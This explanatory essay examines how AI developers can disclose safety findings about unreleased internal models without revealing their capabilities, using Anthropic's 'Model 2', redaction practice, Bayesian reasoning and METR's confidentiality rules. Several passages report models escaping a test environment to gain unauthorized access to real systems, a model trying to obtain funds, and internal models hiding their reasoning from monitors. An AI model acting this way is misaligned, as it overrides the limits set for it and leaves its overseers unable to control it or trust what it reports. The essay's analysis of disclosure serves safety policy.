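# Discussing safety problems in unreleased AI systems without disclosing their capabilities

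## Why is it hard to talk about the safety of an unreleased AI system?

An internal model is an AI model that its developer trains, tests or uses but has not released to the public. Models may stay internal for weeks or months before release, and some are never released. During that time, the developer's staff may make a safety finding, which means they see the model behave dangerously, come to think that it could, or see it escape a safeguard. Outsiders have good reason to want to know about these findings, since the model may be released to them later or affect them even if it never is. The developer has reason to hesitate, because describing what the model did also reveals some of its capabilities.

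*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the "privileged tasks" that companies give to models in-house: AI research, engineering, generating training data for later models, running evaluations, safety research and maintaining the company's own infrastructure. (The paper's term "internally deployed models" also covers models that do this work and are on sale.) If a model doing this work were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend, it could skew safety research or poison the training data of its successors.

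Safety problems tend to appear first inside the company, where outsiders cannot see them. The newest model gets its first real tasks there, with access to code and computers that few customers would grant, and testers sometimes remove its safeguards to see what it is capable of. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described three incidents in which Claude models running without their cyber safeguards reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. One of the models involved was unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

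### The case of Model 2

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page argument about how large the risks from its models are. The report covers the period up to July 15 and discloses an internal model, which Anthropic called only "Model 2".

Anthropic disclosed a fair amount about Model 2's capabilities. The model was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's top model, and staff used it heavily for coding, autonomous agent work and generating data. The improvement was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year. *Chinese Models Close In, and Anthropic "Exposes" a New Model and Safety Accidents Before Its IPO* (Lü, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports results on CoBench, an in-house test of 449 real research and development problems from Anthropic's own work. Model 2 solved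 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would need to score at least 85%.

A second measure, Anthropic's version of a general capability index, put Model 2 only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz converts that gap into roughly one month of ordinary progress. The two measures therefore suggest rather different leads, and Anthropic conceded that its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Outsiders could not check the size of the lead by trying the model, because it was unreleased.

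The reason for keeping Model 2 in-house was much less clear. Anthropic told reporters that it routinely trains "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That statement does not mention danger, but an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), said Anthropic was withholding the model because of concerns over misalignment and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz thought the model might be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Lü thought Anthropic was using risk to advertise performance to investors before its stock market listing.

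These readings partly contradict each other, and the public facts fit most of them. Lü's is the most awkward for Anthropic because even a sincere warning about a powerful model is good news for prospective investors.

### The problem, stated exactly

If a developer reports that a model did something dangerous under certain conditions, anyone who believes the report must also believe that the model can do it under those conditions. Careful wording can't avoid this, because the description of what happened is both what makes the report useful and evidence of what the model can do. Without that description, the report becomes something like "one of our models did something that worried us", which reveals little about the model's capabilities but which nobody can check or act on.

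A warning about an unreleased model may reveal an ability for the first time, and the developer's word may be the only evidence for it. The difficulty is much milder with a released model because outsiders can measure its abilities themselves. A warning then adds little to what rivals already know, and skeptics can try to reproduce the behavior.

Even a decision to delay a release can reveal something about a system's capabilities. In the same August article, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its upcoming model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Disclosing this was responsible, but it also gave competitors a rough idea of how good Astra might be at breaking into computers.

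Redacting the details does not always solve the problem. Anthropic redacted parts of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models from outside the companies. The redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR added that some of them were hard to describe without revealing what was hidden.

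### What a developer may want to hide

Developers tend to call all withheld material "sensitive" or "confidential", but these words cover at least four things: what a model can do, how the company made it, how someone could misuse it, and facts that would merely embarrass the company. Developers should treat these separately, because a report of a safety finding can omit some of them but not others.

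Information about capability is the hardest to remove. Even facts that do not look like test results can reveal it. Charnock and colleagues would like developers to disclose what share of their in-house computing goes to internal models, but they acknowledge that such figures could alert competitors to a new training run long before release, or push them to speed up their own research.

How a company built a model is usually easier to leave out. A reader can understand that a model deceived its testers without knowing how many chips trained it. The exception is a problem caused by the training itself. Mowshowitz's list of failures from the August report includes Anthropic's repeated exposure of its models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. The worry is that a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders reward. Explaining that mistake requires disclosing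 something about how Anthropic trains models.

Misuse information is information that would help an attacker, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards or a description of what the company's monitoring fails to catch. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model might also read and exploit it. Secrecy about this information can often be temporary, because describing a weakness does much less harm once the company has fixed it. For example, government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen the safeguards.

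The last reason for silence is embarrassment. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filter that stops Claude from producing dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors. The same setting switched off the logging that might have exposed the error. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered this more serious than the change in risk rating that led most of the coverage. Disclosing such an error tells rivals almost nothing about building models, and once the filter is fixed, it is of little use to attackers. Anthropic disclosed the error, but a company that preferred not to could easily have found a more respectable reason for staying silent.

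In a report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had cut text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Details about capabilities and methods both count as commercially sensitive. Avoiding embarrassment is not one of the stated reasons, but a reader who sees only a black bar cannot tell why the text was cut. Anthropic partly addressed this by showing the missing text to internal reviewers and some external ones, and asking them whether the cuts were appropriate.

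### Who is listening

Rivals, investors, attackers and foreign governments can also read anything a developer publishes for citizens. This causes much of the difficulty, and most attempts to get around it involve telling different people different amounts. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public high-level or redacted summaries and sending the details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels.

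For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the outside evaluator METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with all four companies taking part. Evaluators with more access can reach different conclusions. In August, Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress, the threshold it had set as an early warning. METR later reviewed a private version of that report and a large amount of other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

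Governments can question developers, and in some places the law requires developers to report to them, but governments may not get full answers. California requires regular summaries of how a developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify which facts about internal models the summaries must contain. After the incidents of July, a follow-up letter published by US congressman Greg Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully, including how an Anthropic model had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding. The lawmakers were asking about safety, but a full answer would also have shown how capable the model was.

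A competitor training a similar model may have more use for a warning about a safety failure than anyone else, because it may be about to run into the same failure. But it is also the reader best placed to profit from the technical details.

### From GPT-2 to Model 2

Developers were withholding models well before 2026, but what they keep from the public has changed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released only a much smaller version at first, citing the danger of misuse, such as the mass production of fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Throughout this "staged release", OpenAI described the full model's capabilities quite freely while withholding the model itself, and the public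 knew its size, design and test results.

OpenAI reversed the arrangement with GPT-4, letting anyone pay to find out what the model did while keeping secret how it was made. It finished training the model in August 2022 and began selling access in March 2023, with a technical report that gave many exam scores but omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without saying which reason applied to which omission.

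Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. It gave this reason in the model's system card, a document that describes a model's tests, abilities and safeguards. Only a limited set of partners received access, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since February 24, six weeks before it published the card, according to *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a third-party summary. Nine days after publishing the card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone and conceded that it trailed Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Four months later, Model 2 had no announced partners or product name.

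### How far ahead internal models are

By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI apparently both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Mills (2026) reported this in an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. If the companies keep future models internal, that policy will widen the gap between their unreleased and public models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

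The description "far more powerful" comes from anonymous sources and is not a measurement. The figures published in August suggest a smaller lead, at least for Model 2 over Mythos 5, but they describe the models as of mid-July and come partly from tests that Anthropic considered no longer very informative. Outside evaluations also lag. METR's (2026) summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 was published on November 9 but covered what METR had observed by September 23, and its fuller assessment was available only in a version that Anthropic had heavily redacted.

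The firmest public evidence of the lead comes from mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than a century and a half, and one of OpenAI's internal models helped to solve hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have, among other things, hidden their reasoning from their monitors, but outsiders cannot check that report without access to the models.

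## How can a safety warning reveal what a system can do?

Rivals usually have some idea of what a company is working on before it publishes a warning, and the warning makes them revise that idea. How far they should revise it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if their suspicion is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, puts this in one line:

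posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4.

In an example with invented numbers, a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has an internal model that can work alone for a week. The company then reports a safety problem, and such a report is 12 times as likely if the company has a model like that as if it doesn't. Multiplying the rival's initial odds of 1:4 by 12 gives 3:1, or a 75% chance. The same report would raise an initial estimate of 2% to only about 20%, and would barely change an estimate of 95%.

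Even a report that never mentions week-long work is evidence of this ability if companies with such models publish that kind of report more often than companies without them. A very alarming report reveals nothing about the ability if it is equally probable either way, because the ratio is then 1.

### The finding itself

A safety warning can reveal what a system can do when the failure it describes takes skill. To break out of a well-built test environment, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in it, which a model without those skills would almost never do. An honest report of the escape is therefore very strong evidence that the model has them. Other failures take no skill, such as when a model deletes the wrong files or when the company itself makes the mistake, as with Anthropic's contractor filter. A developer can describe these failures in detail while revealing little about how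 capable its model is.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. As Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, readers learned from the warning both that the danger called for protective action and that Anthropic had built a model able to discover it. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The case does not clearly show how much a warning reveals by itself, because Anthropic also published summaries of benchmark results, so rivals could read about the model's performance directly. Anthropic withheld the details of unpatched flaws, which protected the software's users but could not hide the model's ability to find such flaws.

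A single success shows that a model can do something, but not how often. A model that escapes once in a thousand attempts poses a very different risk from one that escapes half the time. Readers therefore need the rate to judge the danger, but rivals would also find it useful.

A rival can also benefit from learning only that something is possible. Ding cites a case from mathematics in which OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Such a rumor is useful even without any hint of the method, because research groups have to guess which hard problems are within reach, and the guess is much easier once they hear that somebody has succeeded. A warning that a model has learned to hide its reasoning from its monitors could have a similar effect. Other developers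 would learn that models built with roughly current methods can do this, which would give them a good reason to check their own models but also a clue about how far the methods go.

### Scores, dates and comparisons

Test scores disclose a capability most directly, but the choice of test can be informative even without the score. Developers have little reason to build an expensive test for an ability their models are nowhere near having. A rival who saw only a description of CoBench, Anthropic's in-house research test, could still infer that Anthropic thought it worth measuring how close its models were to replacing its technical staff.

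Companies sometimes replace a number with a statement about a threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that wording with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

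The public wording hid the exact figure quite well, since a reader could not distinguish 1.2 from 1.97. But it also left out the fact most needed by people who wanted to know how close Anthropic was to its own warning line. The protection is also temporary, because if a company repeats such a statement every few months and then has to change the wording, everyone learns that the figure has crossed the threshold since the last report.

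Even the dates in a safety warning can be sensitive. In an August 2026 post on its security, METR (2026) sorted the company data it handles into four categories. It put release dates in the most sensitive category, along with architectures, training processes and internal incidents, and test results from private models in the second most sensitive. The post does not explain the ranking, but rivals could use dates to estimate roughly how far ahead a company is. Suppose a company reports that a model misbehaved in February and releases that model in August. Rivals then know that the model was running six months before they could buy access to it. This complicates incident reporting, because investigators usually want to know when something happened.

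Comparisons between companies can reveal facts about several of them at once. If an evaluator ranks one company's internal model above another's, the lower-ranked company can use its own model's score to infer a minimum for its competitor's. Leaving out the companies' names only partly solves this problem. If an evaluator examines four companies and reports that a model at one of them tried to disable its monitoring, an outsider has four candidates, but each of the three uninvolved companies can rule itself out and has only three.

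In its report on the risks from AI agents inside four developers, METR wrote that it had tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It also let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers could not have told whether a missing company had withdrawn or never joined, so its absence would have revealed little. But a company with something to hide could also have withdrawn without readers knowing.

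### The shape of a redaction

Visible redactions show readers where confidential information has been removed. If a sentence about training speed breaks off where a number should be, readers know what kind of fact is missing and roughly how long it is. The stated reason for a redaction can also be informative. In the November assessment, Anthropic described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". From this description, other AI developers learned that the missing passages contained something they could use.

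A company can avoid this by removing material without marking the gap. In the four-company report, METR explicitly noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies also had other supporting details removed, which most readers will not have noticed. Sensitive evidence can also go into a separate document, so the public text has no gaps to study. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a non-public supplement that contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the questions from a staff survey. For its previous review, METR had instead seen a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

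Unmarked cuts and separate documents reveal less than black bars, but they also keep readers from judging how much of the argument is missing. Readers depend on someone who has seen the full text to tell them whether the missing material matters.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Declining to comment can reveal a capability if the company declines more often when it has the capability than when it doesn't. In the constructed example, the rival again thinks there is a 20% chance that the company has a model that can work alone for a week, and a journalist asks the company whether it does. Suppose the company declines 90% of the time when the answer is yes and 10% of the time when the answer is no. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the rival's estimate to 69%, nearly as high as the full report did. If the company always declines, whatever the answer, the ratio is 1 and the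 estimate stays at 20%. If it always declines when the answer is yes and declines half the time when the answer is no, a refusal raises the estimate to 33%.

To be completely consistent, the company must also refuse to answer when a truthful "no" would help it, such as when a false rumor spreads that one of its models has escaped. If it denies false rumors, people will take its silence about the next rumor as a confession.

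Governments have a standard reply for this situation, usually called the "Glomar response", after a ship. In the early 1970s the CIA set out to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from 16,500 feet down in the Pacific, according to the US National Archives' *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer*. It used a commercial vessel, the Glomar Explorer, which was publicly listed as a research vessel belonging to the Summa Corporation. In March 1975 news organizations reported on the operation, and then on the CIA's attempts to keep the press quiet. A journalist, Harriet Phillippi, requested the CIA's records of those attempts under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the government's involvement, and that even the existence of such records was secret.

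An agency can normally admit that it has a document and still refuse to release it. But confirming that the CIA had records about the Glomar Explorer would have revealed that the ship had a connection to the CIA, as the ACLU of D.C. explains in *Connell v. CIA*, a page about a later case. The refusal to "confirm or deny" was already in use (a Boston railroad gave that answer in 1911 when asked about its plans), but Phillippi's lawsuit made it part of American information law.

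In its ruling on that lawsuit, *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit compared the reply to withholding a document that reads either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not". Phillippi accepted that the government might sometimes refuse in this way, but she objected that the CIA had justified its refusal in sealed affidavits that she could not see or contest. The court agreed with her objection and required the CIA to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it could neither confirm nor deny, and to let her challenge the explanation before any judge relied on secret evidence. One judge dissented, arguing that the law establishing the CIA already exempted it from these requirements. The case went back to the lower court, and the CIA eventually won.

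AI companies can use the same formula, but the Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, so a company that declines to answer a journalist faces no comparable demand to justify its refusal publicly.

Refusing to confirm or deny also doesn't stop outsiders from guessing, and they can guess too high. Bennett (2024) describes how news outlets speculated about what the Glomar Explorer had recovered. Some reported that the crew had found nuclear-tipped torpedoes and a journal of Soviet codes, and others that the ship had brought up the whole submarine, although the operation was only partly successful. In 1981 an appeals court still wondered whether the vessel had been built for "some still-secret third function". A developer that refuses all comment on an internal model may likewise lead its rivals to overestimate the model.

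### Harmless fragments

The government's silence about the ship failed partly because of a tax dispute in Los Angeles. The D.C. Circuit noted in its footnotes that documents the government released in that separate case forced it to retreat from its refusal to confirm or deny any involvement. Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, then maintained that the government could acknowledge owning the ship but nothing further. But the released papers described a "recovery program" that the ship was to carry out for the United States under "commercial cover". Anyone who had read the newspaper stories about a submarine could connect them to the ship's contract.

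Several disclosures can together reveal much more than each does alone, because under Bayes' rule the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Suppose the company in the constructed example advertises for people to supervise long-running AI agents, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. It also publishes a paper about keeping agents on task for several days, which has a ratio of 4. Alone, the advertisement would raise the rival's estimate from 20% to 43%, and the paper would raise it to 50%. Together they have a ratio of 12 and raise it to 75%, as much as the safety report did. A reviewer who assesses each item separately, and clears it if it leaves the estimate at 50% or lower, will approve both and miss their combined effect.

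The multiplication works only if the fragments are independent. If two newspapers quote the same anonymous employee, the second article adds almost nothing to the first. Fragments from different departments of a company are more troublesome, because rivals can collect all of them while each department knows only what it has released itself.

### Is silence bad news?

So far, a company's silence has been informative only if it is selective. The economists Grossman and Milgrom independently published a stronger result in 1981. In their models, a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost reveals it, however poor it is, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

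Suppose five developers have models with safety scores from 1 to 5, and each knows its own score and can prove it for free. If nobody publishes, the public assumes each model has the average score, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 publish because their scores are higher. The average among the silent developers falls to 2, so the developer with 3 publishes. The average then falls to 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes too. Only the developer with 1 is still silent, and its silence reveals its score as clearly as a report would. This process is called unraveling.

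The result requires several conditions, and internal models violate most of them. If it held for these models, the public could safely treat every unexplained silence as a sign of danger, and nobody would need to force companies to disclose anything.

One condition is that disclosure does not harm the developer. Suppose that publishing harms each of the five developers as much as losing 1.2 points of reputation. The developers with 5 and 4 still publish, but the developer with 3 would gain only one point, so it stays silent. The public then cannot distinguish it from the two below it. For an internal model, the harm from publishing includes whatever rivals learn.

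The audience must also know that the company has something to report. Suppose that 30% of companies never ran a certain safety test, 35% ran it and passed, and 35% ran it and failed. If every company that passed says so and the rest stay silent, there is only a 54% chance that a silent company failed, and it can let people think it never ran the test. Outsiders often do not know which tests a developer has run on an internal model, or even that the model exists.

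The five developers could prove their scores, but outsiders usually have to take a developer's word for what an internal model did. A company with a mediocre model could make the same frightening claim as a company with an excellent one, so the claim is weaker evidence of both ability and danger.

Finally, everyone in the audience has to want the same thing, and the company has to know what it is. Bond and Zeng (2018) find in *Silence is Safest* that staying silent can be the safest choice when a company is unsure of its audience's preferences. They also mention a study in which restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them, while fairly good ones did, to stand out from those below. Diners who took a missing rating as bad news would have avoided the cleanest restaurants. According to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), AI suppliers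 can highlight favorable benchmarks while reporting less about limitations and safety risks. Sellers can also delay bad news or obscure it with complexity.

Ding models a situation in which a rival hears the same warning as the people who need it. A laboratory knows whether it has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and whether it has reached an important technical milestone. A warning proves the danger but does not disclose whether the laboratory has reached the milestone. The rival can still infer something about the milestone, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. But an advanced laboratory also loses more if the rival speeds up, so it publishes its findings less often than a less advanced one.

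The invented numbers in this example fit Ding's assumptions. A rival starts out thinking that a laboratory has a 30% chance of having reached the milestone. If it knew that the laboratory had a dangerous finding, it would say 60%. Laboratories with such findings publish them 20% of the time if they have reached the milestone and 30% of the time if they have not. In that case a published warning should leave the rival at 50%:

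(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.5

The warning still reveals something, but less than a leak of the finding would, because the more advanced laboratories are more likely to have kept quiet. Silence reveals hardly anything, lowering the rival's estimate from 30% to about 29% if a quarter of laboratories have a dangerous finding.

Ding's result depends on the assumption that looking advanced only hurts the laboratory, but companies sometimes want to look advanced. Ding cites research on earnings forecasts, which also attract rivals. In that research, the firms with the best long-term prospects had more incentive to publish. If Lü is right that Anthropic was using risk to impress investors, warnings would come disproportionately from companies with strong models, and a rival should treat a warning as more revealing than the finding alone. Nobody has measured which effect is larger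 for AI developers.

### How METR tries to avoid leaks

METR handles secrets from several competing developers, and its staff talk to people at many other organizations. In February 2026 METR publicly described its confidentiality measures, which are mostly meant to prevent accidental disclosures in conversation and through its computer systems.

The policy sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, meaning restricted to particular people within METR. It covers METR's relationships with AI companies, its policy work and its funding, as well as access to unreleased models. Facts about those models are at the most restricted end, open only to the researchers directly involved. They include what a model can do, when METR is evaluating it and which company made it. METR's own methods, tasks and infrastructure are open to more of its staff, and it eventually publishes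 much of that work.

METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on an evaluation can prompt the model or read its output. METR publishes the code for its agents and shares its analysis code with core staff. But for each evaluation it makes a secret copy that only the people working on it can access, because colleagues might learn something from edits to a shared file.

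Documents and chat channels carry labels showing their confidentiality levels, so nobody has to remember them. Staff cannot share a document outside the organization unless they explicitly mark it for that purpose, and METR centrally manages who belongs to each channel. New employees go through background and reference checks and individual training, where they practice answering a colleague's sensitive questions with standard responses from the policy. METR also logs and reviews slips and near misses, and publicly thanks careful staff within the organization.

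The policy includes a list of easy ways to slip up:

- putting sensitive information in the name of a calendar event, which then appears on the screen outside the meeting room
- discussing sensitive matters in a room with poor soundproofing
- betting on public prediction markets about subjects on which METR may have inside knowledge
- confirming that METR does not have access to something

The warning about confirming a lack of access is the least obvious. Suppose people know that METR is testing an unreleased model from one of four companies, and consider all four equally likely. If an employee truthfully says that it isn't the first company's model, the probability for each of the others rises from 25% to 33%. A truthful denial about the second company raises it to 50% for each of the remaining two. If the employee then declines to comment on the third, the listener can probably guess that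 the model is that company's. To avoid this, staff have to decline to comment from the start, even when the honest answer is "no" and seems harmless.

METR's rules for talking about AI companies follow similar reasoning. Employees may comment using only public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or repeat METR's finding that one company's model did better than another's on tests of autonomy. Outside official communications, METR asks them not to make sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to being able to do a certain task. Because the speaker may have tested the companies' internal models, such a statement could be a report on all of them rather than just an opinion.

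Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures work, since a leak might never become public. The August security post describes one near miss, which involved a database rather than careless conversation. In May 2026, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to contain data only from non-sensitive models, but some data from sensitive ones had got into it, and a bug made the unpublished material reachable. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. Attackers looking for weaknesses in METR's systems at the time had probed the same access point, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data.

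## What does disclosure risk, and what does silence cost?

METR takes these precautions because it expects leaks to do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, used the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help somebody cause it. The most obvious kind is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. But a general idea can be dangerous too, even just the idea that an atomic bomb is possible. Drawing attention to public information can also make it more dangerous, since somebody who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and may not know which are best.

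Bostrom catalogued these harms without estimating how common or serious they are, and he thought that in many cases the best response was to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. Calling a safety finding an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to publish it. A developer may worry that rivals will copy its work, that an announcement will intensify competition, that details will help attackers, or that the company will lose money. These worries justify hiding different things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

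### Helping rivals

Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, took unusually strict precautions against copying. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers anything that could help outsiders train neural networks faster, such as leaked code and new techniques. It also forbids staff to reveal that Conjecture is using a published technique, or is interested in using it, because that would draw attention to the technique. Anyone can ask for a project to be kept secret, and the default is to agree. But publishing private information requires the consent of everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

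The policy sets rules but contains no evidence that this much secrecy slows anyone down. The best evidence on this comes from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces the development of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, 23 months after the paper.

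Rethink Priorities also ranked what helped the followers, and put publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first, ahead of sponsored computing power and free software for training large models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but they had not appreciated how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues cite this research in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* to support their view that GPT-3's release probably helped similar models to spread. The finding is a problem for anyone who wants to publish warnings, because a warning about a capability also publicizes it.

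But the secret would probably not have lasted long. Rethink Priorities estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and the research behind it, another group would have made the discovery about six months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. The main obstacle for most would-be imitators was the cost of computing power, which they would have faced anyway. These are one researcher's judgments about a handful of models, from a time when the value of large language models was still news. Leading developers already know that now, but news of a more specific ability might still surprise them.

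More recent estimates also put the advantage in months. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company that open models, which anyone can download, are about three to six months behind the best closed ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the time open models need to catch up has halved with each generation. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, suggests that the gap is probably larger on real work than on benchmarks.

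These comparisons mostly concern models that rivals can use and study. Somebody allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to try to learn what makes it work so well. Outsiders can't prompt an internal model, so how it works may stay secret longer.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, write that stolen or leaked algorithmic insights could compress years of AI progress into a shorter time. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who obtained a year's worth of improvements could therefore do the same work with roughly a third of the computing power. This is a good reason to protect methods, but a report of a safety finding can usually leave them out.

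A few months can still be important if progress is fast enough. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* (2026) estimates that access to an AI company's private information is about as helpful as seeing public information and rumors from 2.5 months in the future. The estimate is informal, but it is close to the median view of the company staff who were asked. It concerns what helps a safety researcher, which is not quite the same as what helps a competitor. Redwood Research adds that two months of information could represent far more during a very rapid period of AI progress. A two-month delay could also matter far more in such a period, so the objection that secrecy gains only a few months is weaker than it was in 2020.

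Among rivals, well-funded companies just behind the leaders probably gain the most from a published warning. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. They were describing attackers, but the same reasoning applies to competitors. A leading developer may already have seen the behavior described in its own models, and a university group cannot afford to reproduce it.

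### Speeding up the race

A warning could also do harm by making rivals hurry, even if it teaches them nothing about methods. Wasil and colleagues describe a cycle in which careful developers cut back on safety to keep up with the others, which puts more pressure on everyone else to do the same. They expect the cycle to be worse if many companies are close together, for example if twenty laboratories could all catch up with the leader within three months. Open publication also helps careless developers disproportionately. Even if 90% of the groups building powerful AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to deploy it without precautions.

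Daniel Kokotajlo once expected announcements of major advances to make rivals race harder. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he writes that he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also doubts that secrecy works against the rivals who matter most to governments. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

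Both views are largely conjecture, since nobody has measured how much harder AI companies work after a rival's announcement. The little evidence available suggests that an announcement can change what rivals work on, even if they were already working as hard as they could. DeepMind and Google were very ambitious before GPT-3, but they were focused on other work. OpenAI's reported rush to the Navier–Stokes problem looks like another example.

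Bostrom imagines a country that can keep its weapons research secret only until it is about one generation ahead of its enemy. If it develops new generations faster, the secrets leak faster too, and both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner without any change in the lead. An AI developer in that position would gain little from hiding its latest model while hurrying to build the next one, and could do more to ease the race by slowing down.

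Wasil and colleagues point out that a company can always publish later but can't take back what it has published, which favors waiting. That is sensible for an algorithm, which will still be useful a year later. It is less convincing for a warning, because a competitor could have the same accident before the developer shares the warning, and that can't be undone either.

### Helping attackers

Whether publishing a weakness helps attackers more than defenders depends on what each side would have known anyway and what it can do with the information. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields on this basis. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy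 was to stop using master keys. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help defenders, because there is hardly any defense against nuclear weapons to improve.

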